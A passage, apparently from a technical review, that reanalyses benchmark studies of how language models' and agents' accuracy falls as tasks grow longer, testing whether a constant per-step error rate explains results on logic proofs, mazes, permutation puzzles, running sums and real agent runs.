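| 2 × T50 | 33% | 25% | 6% |
| 4 × T50 | 20% | 6% | 0.002% |

For a given T50, an agent whose hazard rises during a task is much more reliable on short tasks than one whose hazard is constant. If T50 is two hours, T99 is over 14 minutes with k = 2, 1 minute 44 seconds with a constant hazard, and 73 seconds on the logistic curve.

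Differences between tasks can also hide a rising hazard. Ord shows that if every object's hazard grows as a power of time, but the hazards differ enough in size, with some arbitrarily close to zero, the average survival curve still has the long tail of a declining hazard. If the hazard grows exponentially with time, as it does in human old age, the long tail disappears.

Zhao turns this into an exact limit for METR's curve. If every task follows a Weibull curve with the same k, and tasks differ only in a factor that multiplies the hazard, then some spread of that factor can produce a logistic curve with slope β if and only if k is at least β. A measured β of 0.8 is compatible with a k of 0.8, 1 or 2, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When k is greater than β, the spread must include some tasks that the agent is almost certain to fail. That is plausible for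 a suite that METR built to challenge several generations of models.

### Errors that agents repair

Agents can also notice an error and undo it. Wang and colleagues model this with three states: clean, contaminated and failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability r or fails for good with probability b. If errors are rare, the contaminated share of the surviving runs soon settles at about q/(r + b). Only contaminated runs can fail, so the long-run hazard per step is about q·b/(r + b), which is the rate of new errors multiplied by the share that end in failure rather than repair.

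With the illustrative values q = 3% and b = 5%, raising r from zero to 25% increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6. The same change lowers the long-run hazard from about 3% per step to about 0.5%. Within a task, the hazard starts at zero, because a clean run has to become contaminated before it can fail, and then rises to its long-run level. Repair at a fixed rate therefore can't explain a hazard that declines over a long task. For the hazard to decline, the agent would have to get better at avoiding or repairing errors as it works, for instance by learning how an unfamiliar codebase fits together.

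### Data that could tell the mechanisms apart

METR's curve gives one average success rate for each task length, and agents that fail in very different ways can produce the same averages, whether the curve is logistic or exponential. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, while another always fails at a particular 1% of steps and never fails at the others. If those impossible steps are scattered at random among tasks, both agents have an average success rate of 0.99^N on tasks of N steps, and fitting the averages more closely could not distinguish them.

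Running the same tasks twice would distinguish these agents. At 69 steps, the first agent would succeed both times on 25% of tasks. The second would succeed both times on 50%, because it either always or never completes a given task. The mixture with exponentially distributed rates would do so on 33% of tasks at T50, since its chance of two successes on a task is e^(−2λt), which averages to 1/(1 + 2t/T50). More generally, Ord notes in the Lindy paper that repeated experiments on a single object could distinguish an object that grows more robust from a population whose weaker members fail first.

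Zhao notes that a k above 1 could mean either that the agent's hazard rises as it works or that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human time from one task to the next. Repeated runs alone can't distinguish the two. An experimenter would have to run the same task repeatedly at each of several lengths, for example by stopping it at successive points. Inserting errors on purpose would also show whether the agent repairs them or makes more.

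Records of each step show when a run went wrong and what had happened before, which a pass-or-fail result does not. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyses such records by grouping steps into states, such as planning or reading a tool's output, and estimating the chance of moving from each state to the next, to success or to failure. It then tests whether the current state is enough to predict the next one or whether earlier states also matter. In a simulation study with seven agent frameworks, the chances estimated from half of the runs predicted the success curve of the other half to within 5.3 percentage points at every number of steps. The method has not yet been tried on raw records from SWE-bench, a widely used test of software agents.

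Step-level records have the same weakness as METR's curve if researchers pool them across tasks. Wang and colleagues cite figures for SWE-agent, a coding agent, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next ones worse, or the task may just have been hard. A fairer test would compare many runs of the same task, with and without an early failed edit.

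## Experiments that vary the depth of deduction

METR's data don't include the number of steps in each task. A program that generates logic problems can set that number exactly, so an experimenter can give a model each problem in a single prompt and measure how accuracy changes with the number of steps. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes as a law that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy should fall exponentially with the number of elementary steps. Real models follow this law on some tasks but clearly deviate from it on others.

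### The Prolog benchmark

The Prolog benchmark, from October 2026, has the largest proofs. Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave eight models 200 yes-or-no queries at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half of the queries are provable. The other half use the same programs with one fact changed so that the proof fails. Exactly one rule leads to each conclusion, so a solver never has to choose between rules. An ordinary Prolog interpreter takes half a second to run the largest programs, but the models had to work through them in text.

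Every model was nearly perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to the 50% expected from guessing soon after depth 10. The two best models, both released in April 2026, remained accurate to greater depths. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-5.5 until about depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near 50% by depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16, then fell to 67% at depth 20.

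A constant error rate per rule would also produce this apparent cliff on a chart of accuracy against depth. The number of rules in a proof grows exponentially with depth, so accuracy would plateau for a long stretch and then fall. This table uses average scores for four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models) for the comparison, and its error rates include the correction for guessing.

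| Depth | Rules in the median program | Accuracy | Error rate per level | Error rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 9 | 97.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 23 | 89.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 51 | 84.3% | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 95 | 69.8% | 8.9% | 1.0% |

The error rate per level rises tenfold between depth 2 and depth 10, while the error rate per rule stays between 0.5% and 1%. Branching therefore explains most of the apparent sharp drop in accuracy, and accuracy fits an exponential decay in the number of rules fairly well. The rates at the two ends of the table are the least reliable. The rate at depth 2 rests on seven wrong answers out of 800, and the models did no better at depth 0, where there are no rules to apply. At depth 10, some of the failures came from Qwen models that reached their output limit before answering.

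An error rate of 0.06% per rule matches GPT-5.5's score at depth 20 and predicts scores of 94% at depth 12, 84% at depth 16 and 62% at depth 22. These predictions roughly match the observed pattern without assuming a threshold. Claude Opus 4.7's sharper fall is harder to judge. The median program grows from 320 rules to 666 between depths 14 and 16, but at a constant error rate per rule, this growth can lower accuracy by at most 13 points. Claude was also answering "unprovable" to most questions by then, which suggests that it had begun to default to that answer instead of working through the rules.

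In this benchmark, proof length and prompt length are almost perfectly correlated. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues built 50 programs of depth 10 and asked the four open models questions of every depth about the same programs. Accuracy still fell with depth, from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. The depth-0 accuracy was surprisingly low, because these questions only require looking up a fact and the models had answered 99% of such questions correctly in short programs. The longer text alone caused most of the additional errors on these questions. Corrected for guessing and measured on a log scale, about a third of the accuracy loss at depth 10 was already present at depth 0.

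The models' explanations support the same conclusion. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query at depth 22, it typically began the proof correctly and then claimed that a fact was missing when it was in the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries at that depth on such grounds. GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable but identified the altered fact in only 34 of them. The apparent error rate per inference is therefore partly a rate of overlooking things, which depends on how much text the model has to search.

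### Proofs that need every step

A problem's stated depth can be too high. The generator usually builds one proof of the desired length and gives the model the premises, without checking whether a shorter proof exists. *Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) measured this by counting the steps that every proof must contain, given a fixed set of inference rules. Problems of depth 5 require 4.7 such steps on average in ProofWriter, an older benchmark, but only 2.1 in FLD×2, a popular training and test set. A curve plotted against FLD×2's stated depth would make a model's error rate per step look too low.

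Juran and colleagues' own test, from November 2026, uses problems with proofs of 1 to 20 steps, all of which are needed to solve the problem. The model has to say whether a statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. The table covers the 407 problems where the right answer is "follows" or "contradicts". Wrong answers were almost always "neither", so there is little lucky guessing to correct for. The predictions assume that proof lengths are evenly spread within each band.

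| Required steps | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Prediction for ε = 14% | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 90% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–7 | 45% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| 8–12 | 22% | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| 13–20 | 13% | 9% | 95% | 100% |

A constant error rate of 14% per step fits OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b well except on the shortest proofs, of which there were only 29. Again, the number of steps doesn't explain all the errors. Adding premises hurt this model's performance about as much as a comparable increase in steps, and in every error that the researchers traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text.

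DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on the 407 problems, which contain roughly 4,600 required steps. Its error rate per step is therefore probably below 0.07%, at least 200 times lower than that of gpt-oss-120b. But a perfect score doesn't show the shape of the curve. To test the constant-hazard model on strong models, the proofs must be much longer so that the models fail often enough, and longer proofs also make the prompts longer.

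Results for still newer models come from tasks less like formal deduction. *CodeWalk* (2026) tests whether models can work out how a program's running time grows with its input. Each program is a chain of up to ten stages, with each stage feeding the next. GPT-5.6-Sol was right 68.8% of the time with one stage and 35.0% with ten. Kimi K3 went from 63.8% to 38.8%. If the single-stage score were the step accuracy, p^N would predict 2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 1% for Kimi K3 at ten stages. One reason for the gap may be that only the slowest part of a program determines how its running time grows, so a mistake about a faster stage often doesn't change the answer. N would then be smaller than the number of stages. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, fell from 53.8% with one stage to 3.8% with two, almost entirely because it ran out of time.

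*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports Claude Fable's scores on questions that take two to five linked look-ups in a set of documents. When the evidence was buried among other material, the model scored 68.0% with four look-ups and 71.4% with five. These scores are no basis for estimating ε, because the task is retrieval rather than deduction and nobody has shown that the questions really need the stated number of look-ups.

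### Chains of equalities

*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses what is probably the simplest deduction task. The prompt lists randomly chosen pairs of equal variables, such as a1 = a7 and a7 = a30, and the model has to determine whether two given variables are equal. Depth is the number of equalities on the shortest path between them.

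With 144 variables, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 0.04% of questions wrongly at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as errors multiplying along the chain. But with a constant error rate per step, the error at depth 7 should be only about 2.3 times the error at depth 3, and it was about 20 times as high. The depth-3 figure is one wrong answer in 2,500 and probably rests on very few mistakes, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

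R1 may examine far more variables than the depth suggests, because it doesn't know in advance which links lead to the target. In the sparse networks where errors peaked, each variable has between one and five links on average, so the number of variables within reach can easily double with every level. Four doublings would multiply that number by 16, which is close to the observed rise in errors. A constant error rate per variable examined could therefore produce this curve, although the experiment did not record how many variables R1 examined.

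DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode did much worse. Its error rate was 4.4% at depth 1, about 58% at depth 2 and 85% from depth 3 on. The last figure is well above the 50% that guessing would give, though Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. Two variables have a depth only if a path connects them, so the right answer at every depth is "yes". A model that answers "no" when it fails to find a link will therefore be wrong nearly every time, which would make the usual correction for guessing meaningless.

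*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) gives a more extreme case. In an unbalanced benchmark with three possible answers, a model that always replied "Unknown" would score 66% at depth 0 and 4% at depth 5. This would look like a steep decline in reasoning even though the model did no reasoning at any depth.

### Mazes and permutation puzzles

The most-cited exponential fit comes from pathfinding, not formal deduction. In *seqBench* (Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi, 2025), a prompt describes in sentences a maze of 40 by 40 rooms, including two locked doors and where to find their keys. The model must write out the whole route, and an answer counts only if every action matches the correct solution, so the chance of guessing a long route is practically zero.

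Ramezanali and colleagues ran each maze five times, with 40 mazes for each length of route, and fitted

success = e^(−L/L₀)

where L is the number of actions and L₀ is the length at which success has fallen to 37%. The best of the main models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an L₀ of 85.7. Multiplying by ln 2 gives a half-life of 59 moves, or an error rate of about 1.2% per move. The weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, had an L₀ of 1.6 and a half-life of about one move. The researchers later added GPT-5 and saw the same kind of decline.

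The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as they would if the error rate per step were constant. However, the fitting method makes the fit look better than it is, because it gives the most weight to points that were already close to a straight line. In a second experiment with the same settings, Gemini solved more than 70% of mazes with routes of 40 to 60 moves, where the fitted curve predicts 50% to 63%.

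The position of the first mistake is stronger evidence against the constant-error model. If the error rate per move were constant, a mistake at the fifth move would be equally likely in a 20-move maze and an 80-move maze. Ramezanali and colleagues found it substantially more likely in the 80-move maze. They conclude that the difficulty of the whole problem affects reasoning from the start, which contradicts a fixed, independent chance of error at each step.

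Permutation puzzles give the clearest statistical grounds for rejecting a constant error rate per step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (*The Deterministic Horizon*, 2026) asked twelve models to rearrange up to 16 items by swapping neighbours, and defined depth as the minimum number of swaps needed. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles at depth 10, 34% at depth 30 and fewer than 10% beyond depth 50. A constant error rate that gives 78% at depth 10 would give 47% at depth 30 and 29% at depth 50.

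On 5,000 puzzles, a likelihood-ratio test, which asks whether an extra parameter improves a fit more than chance would, rejected the constant rate in favour of

success = e^(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

In this formula, the error rate starts at 2% per step and rises by about 0.1 percentage points with each step, reaching around 5% by step 30. GPT-4o's accuracy falls to 50% at depth 22, and the other models' accuracy falls to 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

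Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. They argue that as the working grows longer, attention spreads too thinly for the model to keep track of the current arrangement. But their measurements of this spreading account for only about 11% of the increase in errors. They infer the rise by comparing shallow puzzles with deep ones, and deep puzzles are harder to plan from the first move, so the comparison can't distinguish whether GPT-4o became less accurate as it worked or was less accurate throughout the deep puzzles.

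### The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark

The most direct test of p^N uses older models. Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, set three tasks with 5 to 50 steps and asked for the state after every step as well as the final answer:

- In the grid task, the model rotates and shifts a 3 × 3 grid of numbers.
- In the pointer task, it updates seven variables that must always hold different digits.
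- In the relational task, it follows alliances and rivalries among ten agents. Each new relationship can imply others, and the question at the end is what one agent believes about another.

Five models made 40 attempts at each of ten lengths in each of the three tasks, for a total of 6,000 attempts. Chapra and colleagues then found the step accuracy that best fitted each model's final answers on each task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.929 on the grid task, 0.987 on the pointer task and 0.863 on the relationship task. Guessing almost never succeeds on the first two tasks because the answer is a complete grid or list of digits. The near-zero scores on long relationship problems suggest that guessing rarely helps there either.

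The paper reports that the fits explain more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on the grid and pointer tasks. We can use its results for each length to run a check on Claude.

| Steps | Grid: predicted | Grid: observed | Pointers: predicted | Pointers: observed | Relations: predicted | Relations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 58% | 94% | 98% | 48% | 35% |
| 10 | 48% | 25% | 88% | 90% | 23% | 5% |
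| 20 | 23% | 8% | 77% | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| 30 | 11% | 10% | 68% | 58% | 1% | 8% |
| 40 | 5% | 8% | 59% | 58% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10% | 52% | 55% | 0.1% | 5% |

The pointer fit is good. The observations at all ten lengths are within about 10 points of the prediction, which is within the sampling error for 40 attempts.

The published grid fit for Claude, with a step accuracy of 0.929, is poor and explains only about a quarter of the variance. It predicts far too many successes on short problems and too few on the longest. A step accuracy of 0.88 fits much better up to 20 steps. It predicts 53%, 28%, 15% and 8% at 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps, and Claude scored 58%, 25%, 15% and 8%. But Claude's accuracy then stops falling and averages 13% from 25 to 50 steps, where a step accuracy of 0.88 predicts a drop from 4% to 0.2%. The published value is a compromise between the steep early decline and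 the flat scores that follow.

A tail like this could come from a mixture of rates, if some sequences of operations are easy at any length. It also contradicts Chapra and colleagues' claim in the paper that real accuracy must fall faster than p^N because one error makes others more likely. At 50 steps, Claude succeeded four times as often as p^N predicted.

Other models show the reverse pattern. On the grid, the formula fits Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model well, explaining about 92% of the variance for each. On the pointers, it fails for both at five steps, the shortest length, where it predicts 77% for Gemini and 79% for DeepSeek, but they scored 55% and 37.5%. DeepSeek also scored higher at 20 steps (52.5%) than at five, a rise that a constant error rate can't produce.

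The relational task produced too few successes to fit a curve well, since the five models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Chapra and colleagues calculate that Claude's accuracy crosses 50% at 4.7 steps and say that this matches the observations. But they extrapolated that figure, since the shortest problems had five steps and Claude solved only 35% of them. The result also depends on the prompt. At 15 steps, Claude solved none of 20 problems with the standard wording, but 20% with a version that labelled each agent's position.

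Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers had at least one wrong step in the working, but the fits count them as successes. If the models reached those answers by luck, every estimate of ε is too low. For Claude on the pointer task, 262 of 285 correct answers had flawless working. Counting only those raises ε from 1.3% to about 1.6%, when ε is chosen to match average accuracy over the ten lengths. Claude may have repaired some of the wrong steps, so the two figures are best read as lower and upper limits on ε.

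On the relational task, 56% of Claude's correct answers had faulty working. Chapra and colleagues examined 20 of these answers and found no valid alternative line of reasoning in any of them. Claude had few correct answers on this task and more than half of them are in doubt, so an error rate for the task means little.

Faulty working may also explain part of the tail of correct answers on long grid problems, but not all of it. Of Claude's 73 correct grid answers, 31 were on problems with 25 steps or more, and only about 15 of the 73 had a wrong step.

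### One model, several error rates

The better fits come mostly from tasks that don't require the model to search for a solution. The pointer and grid prompts list the operations in order. The Prolog rules are shuffled, but only one route leads to each conclusion. On these tasks a constant rate is a fair approximation, with Claude on the grid as the main exception. In the mazes, the permutation puzzles and the networks of equalities, the model has to search, and the error rate per step of the finished solution is higher for longer problems. The length of a solution doesn't include the work of finding it, which can grow much faster than the solution.

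Even where a constant rate works, it belongs to one model on one kind of task. These are the error rates per step that follow from the fits by Chapra and colleagues:

| Model | Pointers | Grid | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 7.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek chat | 4.5% | 7.6% | 31.6% |

The poor fits make the individual figures rough, but the differences are too large to be artefacts of fitting. Claude's half-life is 53 steps on the pointers, nine on the grid and less than five on the relationships. Its lead over Gemini also depends on the task, since it makes about a quarter as many errors per step on the pointers but does no better on the grid.

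Some of this variation comes from what counts as one step. A pointer operation may change a single digit, while a new alliance can affect any of the 45 pairs among ten agents. Splitting each relational update into smaller steps would lower the error rate per step, but there is no obvious way to make steps in different tasks equal in size.

The error rate per step can change even when the logical steps stay the same. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, Elamparithy and colleagues (2025) tested deductions of depth 0 to 11 in two versions. One stated facts in ordinary words, such as "Batman is kind", and the other replaced the adjectives with strings of random characters. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 93% of the first set correctly and 65% of the second, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-5 scored 100% on both. Irrelevant text has a similar effect. When Ramezanali and colleagues added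 as many misleading facts to their mazes as useful ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on routes of the same length fell from over 70% to about 20%, so its error rate per move at least quadrupled.

Steps within a single task also differ in how likely they are to go wrong. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) classified the mistakes Qwen2.5 models made on several step-by-step tasks. As the problems grew longer, a few types of error became much more common and accounted for most of the lost accuracy, while the combined share of all the others barely changed. The average error rate for such a task therefore depends on how often its problems require the few kinds of step that are hard for the model.

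## Experiments that vary the number of steps an agent must execute

Most deduction experiments record only the final answer. An experimenter who gives a model one instruction or tool call at a time can check the result after every step and see whether the model errs more often at step 50 than at step 5. Accuracy curves alone give only indirect evidence of this.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

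Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The first tests covered seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model completed 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

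All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce that.

The first turn is easier than the others, though, because the total starts at zero and the right answer is just the number in the dictionary. Comparing turn 1 with turn 15 therefore exaggerates how much the models deteriorate. The continued fall in accuracy over later turns is better evidence. Even models that were still accurate at turn 100 got steadily worse when the runs continued. Part of this decline may come from harder arithmetic, because the totals typically reach several hundred by then.

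Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two random numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, accuracy declined slowly, but it declined much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) gave Qwen3 models of the same sizes an even simpler task, a written counter that goes up by one each turn, and they kept the count correctly. The error rate per turn therefore depends on what the turn requires, even when the model and the format stay the same.

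### Errors in the context

Accuracy could fall during a run because the context gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone somewhat reduced their accuracy. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect. But for all the models, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Increasing model size did not remove this effect, called self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it arises because language models are trained to continue text plausibly, so they continue an error-filled text with more errors.

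The run with a correct history matters most for the constant-hazard model, because ε is the chance of a mistake when all earlier steps were right. In that run, ε rises with length for the smaller models and stays close to constant over 100 turns for the largest. Self-conditioning can't change ε in this task, because the first wrong total already makes the run fail unless a later error cancels it.

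Thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer rather than to continue the pattern, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns before the next one begins. They also found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A model that ignores its previous total has to add up all the words again. A wrong total then can't mislead it, but its work grows with every turn, so a turn no longer counts as one step.

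Other fixes worked less well. Asking the models to recheck the total before each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context. Ordinary step-by-step prompting didn't remove self-conditioning in Gemma. Deleting all but the last few turns lengthened error-free runs. This task allows such deletion because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

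*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that errors in the context harm performance. With failed attempts in their context, 11 models performed 10–20% worse on eight reasoning tasks, and their new errors resembled the old ones in structure. Telling the models that the attempts had failed did not fully remove the effect.

Thinking may not always protect a model from its earlier errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that each part of a long answer was less likely to be right when more of the earlier parts were wrong, and that this was as true of reasoning models as of others. But the models made these errors on their own, and a hard problem produces errors both early and late, so the correlation would appear even if the early errors had no influence on the later ones. The experiments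 with rewritten histories by Sinha and colleagues are stronger evidence because they hold the problem fixed, though they cover only one family of thinking models on one task.

### Thousands of steps in one reply

In their last experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave frontier models the whole list of words at once and asked for the final sum. They searched for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy, which was 2,176 steps for GPT-5 and 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are not half-lives, although the paper's general definition of a horizon uses 50% success.

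If the error rate per step is constant, the two other columns of this table follow from that threshold.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% | about 6,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 0.052% | about 1,340 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% | about 1,190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% | about 370 |

The experiment gives only one point on each model's curve, so it can't test whether the rate is constant. The frontier models made only 20 to 50 runs each, so the 80% has a standard error of 6 to 9 percentage points.

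The number of steps is uncertain too. A list of 2,176 words drawn from a dictionary of 100 repeats each word about 22 times, so a model could use far fewer operations by counting the repeats and multiplying. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could in theory do much of the addition in parallel, because the order doesn't matter. They therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the order does matter. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but the models again managed much longer chains when they used it.

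Newer models don't necessarily have lower error rates on a different kind of step. GPT-5.5's results in the Prolog test implied an error rate of about 0.06% per rule, six times GPT-5's rate per word in this experiment. The Prolog steps are harder to find in the text, and the two tests count steps differently.

A closer comparison is Pai and Xian's *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), in which a model works through MD5, an algorithm that reduces a file to a short fingerprint, in 196 dependent tool calls. The result can be checked bit by bit. The formula p^N allows runs this long if ε is small enough, although Pai and Xian present their work as a challenge to pessimistic predictions from p^N. The chance of 196 correct steps is 50% if ε is 0.35%, and 14% if ε is 1%. Pai and Xian also lowered ε by sampling each calculation several times and taking the most common answer.

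### A geometric law with unequal rates

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) fits p^N directly to agents' results. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models on four synthetic tasks of 2 to 32 steps. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of instructions and has to keep account balances, follow a variable through reassignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, ToolQA, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and has to call a tool to find each next node, so it can't plan the route in advance.

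Geometric decay fitted better than a threshold or a straight line in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal concludes that success follows a geometric law. But neither alternative allows the error rate to rise or fall gradually, so the comparison couldn't have detected a moderate departure from a constant rate.

Some published results rule out a constant error rate per step, even without fitting a curve. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of the ToolQA chains with eight steps and 13% of those with 16.

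| Steps | Observed | Prediction if ε = 1.7% | Prediction if ε = 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 97% | 77% |
| 4 | 100% | 93% | 60% |
| 8 | 87% | 87% | 36% |
| 16 | 13% | 76% | 13% |

The lower rate matches the result at eight steps but predicts nearly six times as many successes at 16 steps as there were. The higher rate matches the result at 16 steps but predicts failures at two and four steps that did not happen. All the success rates for this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so there were probably 15 runs at each length. Even with so few runs, chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch. The best compromise, an ε of about 4.5%, predicts seven successes out of 15 at 16 steps, and there were two.

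A Weibull curve through the last two points has a k of nearly 4, so the hazard rises steeply. Part of the rise may have come from the output format rather than the task. Across the study, 21% of runs contained output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, and longer runs did so more often.

Other models failed in ways that compounding errors would not produce. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 7% on four-step chains to 13% on eight-step chains and 33% on 16-step chains. Mittal also writes that eight of the nine models were at or near the ceiling on two-step chains, but the published results show seven.

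Mittal reports that mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first mistake never changed. Agents in the study rarely recovered from an error, so the steps after a first mistake were mostly wrong, and more runs have made one by the later steps. To find out whether ε rises, one would have to count, at each step, only the runs that were still correct before it.

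The study's projections are hard to reconcile with its own formula. Mittal projects 42% success at eight steps from a mean step accuracy of 0.61, but 0.61 to the power of 8 is 2%. Averaging success over cases with different step accuracies would explain the difference. The last column shows an illustrative mix, also with a mean of 0.61, in which 24% of the cases have a step accuracy of almost 100%, 26% have 95% and 50% have 25%.

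| Steps | 0.61^N | Mittal's projection | Average over the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 42% | 41% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 33% | 33% |
| 30 | practically 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 24% | 24% |

The match doesn't prove that Mittal averaged in this way, and many other mixes would fit about as well. If the projections do come from such an average, they don't describe any single agent. The 24% at 100 steps would come almost entirely from cases whose fitted step accuracy is close to 100%, and runs of at most 32 steps are too short to distinguish a step accuracy of 99.9% from one of 100%.

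In the pooled results for the three instruction tasks, each doubling of the number of steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44, which corresponds to a slope (β) of about 0.63 in METR's formula. A single constant error rate per step would give a slope steeper than 1 everywhere, so the pooled curve is too flat to fit one. This is expected, because the curve mixes nine models and three tasks. The curve for Qwen2.5-72B on ToolQA also doesn't fit a single rate, but because it is too steep.

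Mittal also tested whether context length causes the decline. When the software carried the current state forward and cut most of the history, the log-odds fell by 0.69 per doubling instead of 0.44. Putting all the instructions into one prompt lowered success but left the rate of decline about the same. Mittal infers that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text, and that agents lose something useful when their earlier work is removed. Sinha and colleagues found that cutting the history helped in the running-sum task, where only the last total mattered. Whether a shorter context helps seems to depend on what is removed.

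This single-author study used synthetic tasks and models that were old by 2026, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the budget for ToolQA ran out before the 32-step chains. Its error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between its headline law and its individual curves shows how a pooled fit can misrepresent the curves it combines.

### Mistakes in real agent runs

Real tasks have no fixed list of correct steps, so someone has to judge each action. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on models including Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The runs came from three benchmarks: SWE-bench for software repairs, Terminal-Bench for work in a computer terminal, and BixBench for biological data analysis. Software runs averaged 28 steps and terminal runs 33. Every step in the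 software and terminal runs has a human-verified label of correct or incorrect. The researchers released a selection of the runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

Mistakes came in clusters. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution.

| | Software repairs | Terminal work |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
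| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs that still succeeded after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

If errors were independent, the first two rows would be equal. The difference between them doesn't by itself contradict a constant ε, because ε concerns only the first unrepaired mistake. It also doesn't prove self-conditioning, since a hard task can produce several mistakes in a row and a wrong assumption can cause errors in several steps before the agent drops it.

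The first and last rows of the table allow a rough estimate of ε. Multiplying the chance of a new mistake by the share of affected runs that failed gives 0.8% per step for software repairs (3.0% × 28%) and 4.3% for terminal work (5.3% × 81%). The terminal agents made new mistakes less than twice as often as the software agents, but their rate of fatal mistakes was about five times as high. Most of the difference therefore comes from how often the agents recovered from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to feedback. Software agents can use failing tests to detect a mistake and passing tests to confirm the fix, while terminal agents often noticed a problem but found no way to fix it.

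The estimate treats each run as if its first mistake decided the outcome. But about 43% of the failed runs failed gradually, with no single fatal step, so a per-step chance of a fatal mistake fits these runs poorly. Even when a first mistake exists, it is hard to locate. Human annotators agreed well but not perfectly on its position, and the best of six frontier models identified the exact step in only 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs.

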